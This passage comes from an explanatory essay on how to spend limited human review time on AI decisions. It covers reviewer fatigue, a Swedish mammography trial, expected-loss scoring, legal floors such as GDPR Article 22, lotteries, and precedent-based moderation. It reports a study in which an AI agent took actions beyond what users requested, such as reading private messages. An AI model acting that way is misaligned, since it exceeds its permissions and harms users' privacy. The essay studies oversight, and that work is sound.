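Their proposed remedies include planted errors, compulsory breaks, rotation between tasks, and reviewing a finished unit of work all at once instead of step by step. They also suggest watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same. They acknowledge that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance. Reviewers who know about it could also evade it by waiting a few seconds before clicking. The 39% rejection rate for plans gives some support to reviewing larger units, though nobody has shown that the users rejected the right plans.

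### A trial that redirected the second reader

The strongest field test of redirecting human effort is MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a Swedish trial. European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read each woman's mammograms. MASAI tested whether an AI system could be used to decide which mammograms needed a second reader.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to standard double reading or to screening with AI. The AI gave each examination in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10, on a scale set so that about a tenth would get each score. One reader reviewed each examination scored 1 to 9, and two reviewed each one scored 10. Only 7.2% of examinations scored 10.

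Besides setting the number of readers, the AI showed radiologists its score. For scores of 8 and above, they could also turn on marks around suspicious areas after first reading the images without them. Their instructions were to recall women with the top 1% of scores for further tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, report these results:

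| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers detected | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The extra cancers were mostly small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

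Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, since some would never have harmed the woman. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This met the trial's aim of showing that AI screening was not more than 20% worse. Gommers and colleagues told Diagnostic Imaging (2026) that the trial had too few women to show that AI screening was better at preventing interval cancers.

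Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, at the same specificity of 98.5%. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so finding more cancers at screening raises it even if interval cancers don't fall. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the other 65 or so would probably have shown up at a later screening or, in some women, never. Hernström and colleagues found that the AI group had no more low-grade in situ cancers, the kind most likely to be harmless, so earlier detection is the likelier explanation for most of the 65.

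MASAI therefore supports ranking cases by risk and giving the high-risk ones more human time. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from the ranking, since the marks and the visible scores may have mattered as much or more. It also provides no direct evidence about cases that nobody reviews, because the review share stayed at 100%. At least one radiologist read every woman's images, and the AI determined which ones got a second reading. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* notes that the trial took place in one country, with one AI system and fairly experienced radiologists.

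### Why the radiologists did better

The radiologists in the standard group caught 74% of cancers without AI, while the testers in Anthropic's experiment caught 14% of dangerous commands. Rarity can't explain the gap, because about 7 in 1,000 women had a cancer diagnosed during the trial, while one dangerous command per session would be 10 in 1,000 prompts even if each session had 100 prompts.

| | Radiologists in MASAI | Testers in Anthropic's experiment |
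|---|---|---|
| Question | Does this woman need more tests? | May the agent run this command? |
| Main task | Reading mammograms | Finishing a coding task |
| Relevant experience | Mostly over five years of screening | Professional testers, with no warning of what to look for |
| Effect of saying "stop" on own work | Little | Interrupts the task |
| Help with hard cases | Second reader or a joint meeting | None |

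The radiologists also learned from their decisions, because the women they recalled had further tests. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that cancer detection in the AI group was 6.1 per 1,000 in a first analysis of 80,033 women, and it was 6.4 in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that readers may have improved as they got used to the AI. By contrast, a developer who approves a harmful command may never connect it with the damage.

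The radiologists also overrode many of the software's flags. They recalled only 38.9% of the women in the extra-high-risk group, despite the instruction to recall them unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. If they had followed the AI more closely, there would have been many more false alarms.

No study has changed these conditions one at a time, so nobody knows which matters most. I would put the most weight on whether reviewing is the person's main job. A developer who stops to read a command delays their own work, and Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should oversee an AI system if they benefit from approving its output. If they are right, an organisation with a hundred hours of review time would do better to give it to a few people who only review during those hours than to interrupt everybody throughout the day. This is harder to do for value questions like the eulogy,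 because the daughter is the best judge and also the person most eager to finish.

### When to review less than the hours allow

If reviewers become less accurate as their load increases, filling every available hour can do harm, as in the simulations of tired reviewers. An extra review is worthwhile only if it catches more errors than it causes the reviewer to miss on other cases.

Suppose a reviewer has time for 200 cases in a session, and catches a share of errors equal to

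0.9 − 0.003 × (number of cases in the session)

so 67.5% with 75 cases and 30% with 200. The numbers are invented, and the fall is steep. The table sets the loss avoided with 200 reviews at 100. Its last column uses the Pareto law with exponent 1.5, under which the total loss at stake in the top-ranked cases grows with the cube root of their number.

| Reviews in the session | Share of errors caught | Loss avoided, all cases equal | Loss avoided, concentrated |
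|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 67.5% | 84 | 162 |
| 150 | 45% | 113 | 136 |
| 200 | 30% | 100 | 100 |

When potential losses are equal across cases, the best number of reviews is 150, three-quarters of what the reviewer's hours allow. When losses are concentrated, the best number is 75, because later cases on the list add little and reviewing them takes attention from the important cases at the top. More hours from the same reviewer would then not reduce losses further, but a second reviewer with 75 cases of their own would raise the loss avoided by 26%.

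The result depends on load affecting every case in the session. As with Turan's simulated reviewer, a team loses much less if it can review its most important cases first, because only the last cases are reviewed poorly. This ordering helps less if people skim from the start because they know how many cases are coming. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that there was "no way" to go through all the permission requests.

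Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of how much a lighter load would help. Suppose a session has 100 prompts, and people catch 17% of dangerous commands in the first half and 5% in the second, or 11% overall. If a filter approved half of the prompts automatically, people would see only 50 and catch 17% of the dangerous ones among them. They would catch more dangerous commands than before unless the filter let through more than about 35% of them. But people would still approve 83% of the dangerous commands they saw. Most of the failure in that experiment was already present early in the session, before the load had built up, and reducing the number of prompts would not fix it.

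The breast-screening evidence gives no reason to cut the workload of specialists who already read in short batches. An organisation needs to know whether its own reviewers catch fewer errors late in a shift, and it can find out by planting known errors early and late. To have a good chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 60%, it would need about 80 planted errors early and 80 late. Ten reviewers who each saw one of each per shift would reach that total in eight shifts.

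For value questions, errors planted to test reviewers have to be ones that everybody would recognise, such as the wrong name for the dead man in a eulogy. A reviewer who misses the name isn't reading, but catching it doesn't show how well the reviewer judges value questions, such as whether the eulogy should leave out the man's drinking.

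## Which value questions can go unreviewed

Even attentive reviewers can see only a small share of value questions, so someone has to decide which ones the system answers alone.

An organisation can decide which value questions go unreviewed in three main ways. It can rank questions by the loss a review would prevent, guarantee certain people a human decision regardless of the ranking, or give everyone at least some chance of review. The choice of method changes which cases from the same week's work get reviewed.

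### Ranking by expected loss

A value question can go unreviewed if reviewers would rarely change the answer, if little is lost when the answer is wrong, or if the organisation can repair the loss afterwards. Multiplying the three gives a score that falls close to zero whenever one of them does:

score = overturn rate × loss × unrecoverable share / minutes per review

The overturn rate is a proxy for the gap between the system's error rate and the reviewer's, which nobody can calculate without known correct answers. The unrecoverable share is the part of the loss that remains after an appeal, an apology or compensation. Dividing by minutes makes the score a benefit per minute, as in the earlier ranking rule.

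Here are three invented cases:

| Question | Overturn rate | Loss if wrong | Unrecoverable share | Minutes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to word a refusal | 20% | 1 | 10% | 2 | 0.01 |
| Which family gets a home | 10% | 500 | 50% | 30 | 0.83 |
| Whether to tell a relative a patient's diagnosis | 5% | 1,000 | 100% | 20 | 2.5 |

Refusals are the lowest priority for review, even though reviewers disagree with the system about them most often, because someone who gets a clumsy refusal can ask again. Other mistakes are harder to reverse. A family wrongly denied a home may win an appeal, but only after months in a hostel, and disclosing someone's diagnosis to their sister can't be undone.

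Suppose a city's health and housing service faces 5,000 refusals, 100 housing decisions and 60 diagnosis questions in a week, and its reviewers have 3,000 minutes. Reviewing all 60 diagnosis questions takes 1,200 minutes and avoids 3,000 units of unrecoverable loss. In the other 1,800 minutes, reviewers can check 60 housing decisions and avoid another 1,500 units, for a total of 4,500. If they started instead with the refusals, which are the most contested questions, they would spend the whole week on 1,500 of them and avoid 30 units.

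How much of a loss can be recovered depends on whether people appeal. The 50% figure for housing assumes that every wronged family does. If only 40% do, appeals repair a fifth of the loss instead of half, and the score rises from 0.83 to 1.33. Families who can't read the language of the decision letter are among the least likely to appeal, so they have the most to gain from a review beforehand.

A class with a low average score can also contain a few terrible cases. Suppose one refusal in a thousand goes to someone in despair, for whom bad wording could mean an unrecoverable loss of 1,000 units. With the same overturn rate, these cases raise the average score for refusals from 0.01 to 0.11. If the system could recognise the five refusals of this kind that it sends each week, each would score 100 and go to the top of the list. It is therefore risky to leave a whole class unreviewed just because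 its typical case is harmless.

The score treats each mistake as separate, although an AI agent may build later actions on earlier ones that nobody checked. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, model this with an expected cost per action of

c × (1 − a) + h × a × (1 + β × a)

where a is the share of actions without review, c is the cost of a review, h is the expected harm from an unreviewed action, and β measures how strongly errors spread. If errors don't spread, the best policy is to review everything when h exceeds c and nothing when it doesn't. With h at 30% of c and β = 1.5, people should review about 22% of actions, although each one is worth less than its review. But this costs only 3% less than reviewing nothing. The book presents the model as conceptual, and nobody has estimated its parameters.

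### Losses that nobody can undo

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed that a simple comparison of expected values omits a disadvantage of irreversible actions. They considered a planner deciding whether to develop a natural area. Development destroys the area permanently, but a planner who waits can still develop it later, and may know more about its value by then. Keeping that choice open has value even for someone who doesn't mind risk.

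The same reasoning applies to the diagnosis. Suppose a patient's sister phones the ward, and there is a 95% chance that he would want her to know it. Telling her now gains 100 units if he would, because she can come at once, and loses 1,000 if he wouldn't. The expected value is 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000, or 45 units. Saying nothing is worth zero, so telling her seems right.

But the assistant could promise her a call the next day, and a nurse could ask the patient in the meantime. The delay reduces the benefit of telling her, to 80 units, but she finds out only if he agrees, so the expected value is 0.95 × 80, or 76. If the ward waited a day without asking him, the expected value of telling her would be only 26. Economists call this difference of 50 units the quasi-option value, the gain from being able to learn something before taking an irreversible step.

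Review should therefore come before an irreversible answer takes effect, because a reviewer who finds a mistake afterwards can do little about it. Timing matters less for reversible answers. The daughter can change the assistant's eulogy until the funeral, so the company can leave it unreviewed as long as she learns in time that it omits the drinking.

Waiting has this extra value only if somebody will learn something. If the patient is unconscious and nobody knows his wishes, waiting is worth 26 units and telling his sister now is worth 45. Waiting can also be irreversible, since if he may die tonight, she could lose her only chance to say goodbye. The argument therefore supports whichever action keeps the other one possible, even when that action looks less cautious.

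### How a score can pass over people in need

*AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) describes a model for allocating humanitarian aid. The model scores the strength of each household's claim, and a planner then chooses aid packages by how much need they meet per dollar. Nowak tested the planner on 400,000 invented households with a budget of $12 million. Of the 1,000 households with the strongest claims, only 384 received aid.

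The other 616 had almost the same scores and were slightly worse off, but they cost more to help. Their basic needs typically cost $163 a month, compared with $105 for those who got aid, mostly because their households were larger. One household that could pay for only 3% of its basic needs received nothing, while another that could already pay for 94% received a small transfer because $40 was enough to close the gap.

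Dividing by review minutes can have the same effect. If a housing case takes an hour instead of half an hour because the family needs an interpreter, its score drops from 0.83 to 0.42. The family has as much at stake as any other, but its case ranks below every simpler one. Nowak writes that anyone who found this pattern unacceptable would need to add an explicit equity constraint to such a planner.

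### Guaranteeing some people a human decision

One such constraint is a floor, which guarantees certain people a human decision whatever their score. The argument for it is that when a family loses a home or food aid, a person should have to answer for the decision. The family can ask a housing officer why and tell the officer something the application form had no space for.

Adding a penalty to the score, say 100 units of loss whenever the service turns someone down without a hearing, is weaker than setting a floor. A large enough loss elsewhere can outweigh the penalty, while the floor applies whatever else is at stake. The disagreement is over whether a hearing is one benefit among others or something the organisation has to provide first.

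European law already contains a floor of this kind. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal effects on them or "similarly significantly" affect them (GDPR.eu, *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*).

The rule against automating such decisions has three exceptions. An organisation may automate one if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Ireland's Data Protection Commission explains in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* that the organisation must even then protect the person's rights, for example by letting them obtain human intervention.

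The word "solely" leaves room for dispute. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018 say that an employee who routinely applies the system's results without influencing them doesn't count as human involvement. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on credit scores from the German company SCHUFA. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. (The UK has replaced the article with its own Articles 22A to 22D, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*.)

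Of the three invented cases, Article 22 most clearly covers the choice of which family gets a home. It wouldn't cover the wording of a refusal, and it probably wouldn't cover telling a relative a diagnosis, which medical confidentiality rules govern. So the case with the highest score falls outside this legal minimum.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced in INNOQ's *Article 14*, requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to interpret the system's output, override or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system too much. A system could meet all these requirements even if people reviewed only one decision in a thousand. The article sets a number of reviewers only for remote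 biometric identification, where two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

These requirements don't apply yet. The general start date was 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, now have until 2 December 2027, and systems embedded in regulated products have until 2 August 2028 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The 2027 deadline covers AI that a public authority uses to decide who is eligible for essential assistance.

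Nowak's laboratory has adopted a design rule that its aid system may put a household in a queue for human review but "may not reject anyone on its own". The rule is stricter than either law in that it has no exceptions for contracts or consent. Nowak defends it by pointing to the Dutch childcare benefits affair and Australia's Robodebt, two scandals in which governments wrongly demanded money from welfare recipients. The rule is not a norm of the aid sector, though.

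The rule also doesn't guarantee that anyone will read a given case. In Nowak's test, 290,350 households received no aid. The software rejected none of them, but their plans ranked too low to be funded. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take a person about 9,700 hours. A rule like this needs a deadline, because a household that never reaches the top of the list is in effect rejected without anyone having to sign the decision.

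### What a floor costs

Suppose the city guarantees a human decision to all 100 families in the housing class. At 30 minutes each, these reviews use the entire 3,000-minute budget. Reviewers no longer see any diagnosis questions, so they prevent 2,500 units of unrecoverable loss instead of 4,500. On average, 40 more families get a human decision and four of them get a different result, but three patients have a diagnosis disclosed that a reviewer would have kept private.

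Darapaneni and colleagues treat a legal floor as a constraint that holds however much loss it adds, and give Article 22 as their example. The constraint's shadow price is the loss the organisation could have avoided without it. In this example, spending half an hour on diagnosis questions avoids 75 units of loss, while spending it on reviewing one more family avoids 25. Each extra family therefore adds 50 units of loss, and the 40 extra families account for the difference of 2,000.

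Someone who puts the loss from a wrong housing decision above 1,500 units, instead of at 500, would not see this as a sacrifice. They would rank housing ahead of diagnoses and review all 100 families without any floor. Some disputes about floors are therefore disagreements about how large the losses from wrong decisions are. The other disputes involve people who would keep the guarantee even if they accepted the original numbers.

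If 110 families applied, the floor alone would take 3,300 minutes, more than the reviewers have. The city could hire more reviewers, make some families wait or shorten each review. Shorter reviews are the hardest to notice. Ten minutes per family would free most of the budget, but if the officer only confirms what is on the screen, no person has decided the case. A floor should therefore define what counts as a review, including how long it takes and the officer's power to change the result.

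The city could instead guarantee a human decision only to people who ask for one. If 30 of the 100 families ask, their reviews take 900 minutes. That leaves time for all 60 diagnosis questions and another 30 families, so the city reviews as many cases of each kind as it would without a floor. If the families who ask are typical, the city loses nothing by guaranteeing reviews unless more than 60 ask. But people have to know about the right and feel able to use it, and a family that has just arrived in the country may never ask.

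### Giving everyone a chance of review

A ranking can steer reviewers away from a group that the system misjudges, because the system may be confident about its mistakes. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested models on five image and text datasets. As the models abstained on more of their least certain cases, average accuracy on the remaining cases rose, but the accuracy gap between groups often widened, and for some groups accuracy fell.

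The problem was worst when a model relied on a misleading shortcut. In one dataset, most photographs of waterbirds showed water in the background. A model that had learned to identify waterbirds by the water could confidently misclassify one photographed on land.

Suppose a service classifies messages as rude or not rude, and handles 9,000 from a majority group and 1,000 from speakers of a minority dialect. It misclassifies 450 of the majority's messages (5%) and 200 of the minority's (20%). Its confidence is low for 900 majority messages, which include 360 of the 450 errors. But its confidence is usually high when it misclassifies the dialect, so it is low for only 20 minority messages, which include 4 of the 200 errors.

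If reviewers correct every mistake in those 920 messages, the majority's error rate falls from 5% to 1%, while the minority's falls from 20% to 19.6%. The total number of mistakes drops from 650 to 286, so a manager who looks only at the total will think review is working well. But review raises the ratio of the minority's error rate to the majority's from four to almost twenty.

Choosing all 920 messages by lottery would treat the groups alike, but reviewers would find only about 60 mistakes instead of 364. A more promising option is a small quota, with 100 of the reviews going to minority messages drawn at random. Reviewers would find about 20 mistakes in those messages and learn that the system's confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy for this group, so the designer could correct the ranking. Training can also help. Jones and colleagues found that abstaining improved the results for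 every group when models were trained to have similar accuracy across groups before any abstention.

A quota helps only if the reviewers judge the group's cases more accurately than the system does. Reviewers who also treat the dialect as rude would approve the system's mistakes, so the choice of reviewers can matter as much as the number of reviews.

Some people are missing from the ranking. Nowak cites research on Novissi, an aid programme in Togo that used mobile phone data to find poor households. In Togo, 79% of men and 53% of women own a phone. Reviewing the programme's least certain scores would not have helped people it had no phone data on.

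A quota of the wrong size can also backfire. Nowak tested a rule that admitted only the neediest 15% of households to the aid planner, using survey data on 1,154 households in Kismayo, Somalia. About 32% of those households were in the two worst categories of food insecurity. The planner missed 23% of them without the rule and 62% with it, and the rule left almost half of the money unspent. Raising the limit to 30% still left out 38% of them. On 10,000 synthetic households, by contrast, a 30% limit reduced the share missed from 36% to 24%, and the predicted improvement in diet per dollar fell by less than 3%.

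Another justification for lotteries doesn't depend on the system's mistakes. Broome (1990) argues in *Fairness* that when several people have equal claims to something that can't go to all of them, a lottery at least gives each an equal chance. In the city's week, all 100 families have the same score, but reviewers have time for only 60. Drawing them by lot gives each family a 60% chance of review and avoids as much loss as any other way of choosing. If the city took the first 60 applications instead, it would favour families who knew how to apply early.

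### Comparing the rules on one week of cases

Under the last rule in this table, reviewers check the case of every family that asks, assuming that 30 do. They also check at least 1% of refusals, chosen at random, and use the score to decide how to spend their remaining time.

| Rule | Diagnoses reviewed | Families reviewed | Refusals reviewed | Loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most contested first | 0 | 0 | 1,500 | 30 |
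| Equal chance for every case | 13 | 21 | 1,056 | about 1,180 |
| Human decision for every family | 0 | 100 | 0 | 2,500 |
| Highest score first | 60 | 60 | 0 | 4,500 |
| Requests, random refusals, then score | 60 | 56 | 60 | about 4,400 |

The combined rule avoids only about 2% less loss than following the score alone. In return, any family can insist on a human decision, and the city has some chance of discovering that its refusals do more harm than it assumed. The loss avoided depends on how many families ask. If 90 did, reviewers would have time for only ten diagnosis questions, and the loss avoided would fall to about 2,750 units.

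A one-in-a-hundred chance of review does very little for the person who gets a bad refusal. It mainly helps the organisation learn, so it can't replace guaranteed review for someone who deserves an answer in their own case.

### An overturned answer may not have been wrong

The figures above are correct only if reviewers improve every answer they change. On a value question, a change may only replace one defensible answer with another, or make the answer worse. The benefit is the share of answers reviewers improve minus the share they make worse, while the overturn rate is the sum of the two. If reviewers change 10% of housing decisions, improving eight in ten of those and worsening the other two, the net benefit is 6% and the score falls from 0.83 to 0.5. If they improve half and worsen half, the net benefit is zero.

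One way to interpret an overturn rate is to compare it with how often reviewers disagree with each other. Suppose reviewers overturn 10% of the system's choices in housing cases. Two reviewers could decide the same cases without seeing those choices. If they disagree with each other on 10% of cases, the system differs from a reviewer no more than another reviewer would, so the overturn rate is weak evidence against it. If they disagree on only 3%, the system differs from the reviewers more than they differ from each other. A third person could then compare the competing answers without knowing which came from the system. These checks still miss any bias that all the reviewers share.

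A low overturn rate may mean that the system's answers are good, that reviewers approve whatever they see, or that reviewers can't tell whether an answer is good, as when company staff review a eulogy for someone they never met. Before an organisation exempts a class of questions from review because reviewers rarely change the answers, it should test a sample of cases. Reviewers who are attentive and know enough to judge should decide each case before they see the system's answer.

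### Someone has to judge the stakes

With thousands of cases a day, the system itself will often have to estimate how much is at stake. Its estimate can fail for the same reason as its answer. An assistant that treats the father's drinking as a point of style will leave it out and also rate the choice as minor. If it puts the loss at 1 unit when the family would put it at 200, the case gets a two-hundredth of the score it should have and probably never reaches a reviewer. Hiring more reviewers wouldn't fix this unless they worked much further down the list.

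A designer can limit the damage by having people set the stakes for broad classes in advance. For example, any message about a death, a diagnosis or a child could get a minimum stake that the system can raise but not lower. Reviewing randomly drawn cases shows whether a class deserves a higher minimum, and complaints show where people felt a loss nobody had expected. Such classes are crude and will send some trivial messages to reviewers, but they don't depend on the system noticing that it has missed something.

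Even then, people disagree about stakes. Suppose half of patients wouldn't mind a sister hearing the diagnosis, while the other half would put the loss at 2,000 units. The average is the 1,000 used above, which is right for none of them. The true score is zero for the first half and 5 for the second. Reviewers who go by the average spend half of their time on patients who don't mind, so it would work better to ask each patient on admission.

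Nowak raises the same concern about aid, where a single score fitted to judgements from many cultures could produce a rule that none of those cultures holds. AllotNet therefore learns several sets of weights and links them to features of the people making the judgements. Nowak plans to collect those judgements through a survey in six languages. He has so far trained the model only on invented answers, so its results aren't yet evidence of what people value.

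### Oversight as cover for a bad system

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, objects to the kind of guarantee that floors provide. Green examined 41 policies and concluded that they rely on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes, which the evidence suggests people can't do reliably, and that the promise of a human check lets governments adopt flawed systems they might otherwise have had to reject. An expert quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* similarly complains that too many people treat oversight as a "panacea".

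The objection is especially strong when the review budget is small. An agency can truthfully say that trained staff oversee its system even if they review only one decision in a thousand. When something goes wrong, the agency can blame the officer who approved the case, even though the officer had two minutes to review it and no say in how the system worked.

One reply is that some people oversee software well, like the radiologists in the Swedish screening trial, even if most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment did not. Green's proposal allows for this difference. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its planned oversight works. The public could then approve or reject the plan. A hospital could cite the trial as evidence, but a company relying on permission prompts would have little evidence to cite.

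Nowak accepts much of Green's argument and claims less for the queueing rule than defenders of oversight usually do. The rule prevents the software from turning anyone away, but Nowak doesn't present it as a fix for a bad ranking. It still has some value if reviewers are mediocre, because a person has to sign each refusal and the household can question that person.

Green's objection also suggests that, before setting any floor or score, an agency could ask whether the system would be acceptable if nobody reviewed its decisions. If it wouldn't be, reviewing one decision in a thousand makes it acceptable only if the agency can show that those reviews cover nearly all the decisions that would have done serious harm.

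## Reviewing rules instead of cases, and what happens to the rest

When people review one case in a thousand, the other 999 often raise questions that somebody has already answered. A person can then settle the question once instead of settling each case. If a ruling covers n similar cases, its benefit is roughly

benefit of a ruling = n × s × (p − q)

This is the benefit of reviewing one case multiplied by n, with q now standing for the chance that the ruling is wrong.

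Multiplying by n can reverse the order of the review list. In the city's health service, checking whether to tell a relative a patient's diagnosis took 20 minutes and avoided 50 units of loss. Suppose an assistant writes 100,000 condolence notes a month and must choose between "died" and "passed away" when the user gives no hint. The worse choice loses 0.02 units per note. There is a 30% chance that the system's default is the worse choice, and a 10% chance that a reviewer would pick wrongly. Reviewing a single note avoids 0.004 units, too little to justify a review. A ruling for all the notes also takes 20 minutes but avoids 400 units, eight times as much as the diagnosis review.

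A wrong ruling also does 100,000 times the harm. If reviewers decided each note separately and got 10% wrong, the loss would be about 200 units every month. A single ruling has the same expected loss, but it comes as a 10% chance of losing 2,000 units a month until somebody notices. Second opinions are therefore worth more on rulings than on cases. If three reviewers err independently, their majority is wrong 2.8% of the time, so two more opinions take 40 minutes and avoid another 144 units of expected loss. That is 3.6 units a minute, compared with 2.5 for a diagnosis.

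Under this calculation, three people should consider the wording of condolence notes before anyone considers a diagnosis. Some readers will reject the calculation for that reason, because in it 100,000 slightly awkward notes outweigh a breach of confidence. They would need to set a guaranteed minimum of review for the diagnosis cases.

The benefit is only "roughly" n times as large because similar cases are rarely identical. A ruling that eulogies should leave out a father's drinking might suit half of the families. A ruling that the assistant should ask before leaving out something the user mentioned would suit nearly all of them, though it would add a message to each conversation. On value questions, rulings about how to decide will often cover more cases than rulings about the answer.

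### When a rule is worth making

Legal scholars have studied the same choice. A speed limit is a rule, because lawmakers set its content before anyone drives. "Drive with reasonable care" is a standard, and a court works out what it means after an accident. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules versus Standards*, observes that rules usually take more work to create, while standards take more work to interpret and apply. A rule is therefore the better choice when the same situation comes up often. If drafting a rule takes 40 hours and deciding a case takes ten minutes, the rule saves time from the 241st case onwards.

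Rules don't have to be crude, though people often object that they are and that they catch cases they shouldn't. Kaplow separates how detailed a law is from when its content is set, so a rule can have many exceptions and a standard can be applied crudely. A designer who finds the eulogy rule too blunt could add an exception for families who have already said what they want, without going back to deciding every case.

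Applying a badly fitting rule more often doesn't reduce its loss per case. If a rule gives the wrong answer in 5% of cases and each mistake loses 20 units, it loses 1 unit per case on average, however often the question arises. Individual review might do better, but an organisation that can review only one case in a thousand can't review them all, so its rule only has to beat the system's unaided answer.

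Written rules also leave room for judgement. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) had two AI models apply the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky. When one model labelled a post rude and the other labelled it safe, human annotators agreed on the better decision in only 40% of cases.

In *Second-Order Decisions*, Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit (1999) describe rules as one of several strategies people use to avoid deciding every case on its merits. Choosing one of these strategies is a second-order decision. Rules take effort beforehand but little afterwards. Taking small steps, or picking an option without weighing the reasons, takes little effort at either time. Other strategies take little effort beforehand because they shift the burden to others, as described in the reprint in *Decisions about Decisions* (2023). Delegation, which includes deferral, is one of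 these.

Once the reviewers have no capacity left, the system cannot pass them any more cases. The organisation then has to do more of the thinking in advance or choose steps it can undo. It could also let the system choose when the options are about equally good, as "died" and "passed away" may well be.

### People who prefer to be asked

Rules save review time only if people commit to them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), the study mentioned earlier, tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry who supervised an AI agent. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or refused every action. Another group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting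 something.

The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group that wrote them blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach. Total time, including writing the rules, was not reliably lower. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision until the agent was about to act. They then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about.

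The few firm rules did better than people deciding case by case. In Yan's data, "allow" and "never" rules settled 46 overreaching actions and blocked 31 (67%), while people blocked 33% when asked. The comparison is weak, because people who choose "never" are probably more cautious to begin with, and because ten of the 16 "never" rules covered private information, where every action in the test was overreach. Still, an organisation that invites people to write rules should check how many of them allow or block any actions.

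### How well stored rulings transfer

People can decide example cases instead of writing rules, and let software apply those decisions to similar cases. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a moderation system that researchers at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu built this way. A model reduces each new post to a few quotations, a core claim, a topic and a type of expression. The system then finds the 16 most similar posts that moderators have already labelled, and applies the most common label among those that are similar enough. A post with no close match goes to a person.

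The test used 50,000 posts on hostility between men and women, which 20 moderators had sorted into four levels of risk. With 40,000 of the posts as precedents, the system's average precision (the share of its labels that were right) was 85%, and its average recall (the share of posts at each level that it found) was 84%. A new policy then changed the correct label for a fifth of the posts. After the researchers updated the stored labels, without retraining anything, both figures were 83%. A model fine-tuned in the ordinary way dropped from about 77% to 65%.

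Rulings transferred well within one topic and one team of moderators. But the library held eight rulings for every test post, so it is unclear how few would have been enough. If a fifth of the labels change, staff also have to revise about 8,000 rulings, which takes about 130 hours at a minute each unless they can change them in bulk. Lu and colleagues warn against storing many near-identical cases, since one repeated mistake can then outweigh correct rulings.

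Transfer also depends on the model that uses the precedents. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, gave two models the full list of rules, with and without the five most similar past decisions. The models had to identify which rule, if any, a post broke. Precedents raised one model's accuracy by 5 points on a broad set of Reddit communities, 12 points on six large ones, and 22 points on Facebook's hate-speech policy, but its accuracy was still only 52% to 65%. The other model gained 1.4 points on the broad Reddit test, lost 1.4 on the large communities, and reached 16% on the Facebook policy.

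A stricter approach reuses a ruling only when the new case matches an old one exactly. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) replayed 271,035 recorded decisions this way in *Guarded Commits*. The last column below follows from their figures.

| Decisions | Reviews avoided | Reused rulings that differed from the person's actual decision |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes proposed by AI agents | 0.9% | about 4% |
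| Machine translations for Wikipedia | 16.8% | 32% |
| Suggestions to writers | 72% | 38% |

A difference isn't always a mistake, since a translator may have polished a sentence that was already acceptable. For the writers, two decisions matched if they had the same preceding text and prompt template, so a match could pair people with different tastes, or even decisions about different suggestions. The decisions that repeated most often were also the ones on which people differed most. With three datasets, this could be chance, but it is discouraging for value questions, where the missing detail is often what the person wants.

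A broader rule did worse. It skipped review for short, low-risk translations that had passed automatic checks on terminology and structure. This avoided another 8% of reviews, but people had decided differently from the rule in about 63% of those cases. Bindschaedler and colleagues could trace the problem to this rule because their design records the basis for every decision. The design also forbids using a reused ruling as a precedent, so each one leads back to a human decision or a rule the organisation has approved. Otherwise, small mismatches could build up with each successive reuse.

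### Predicting what a person would decide

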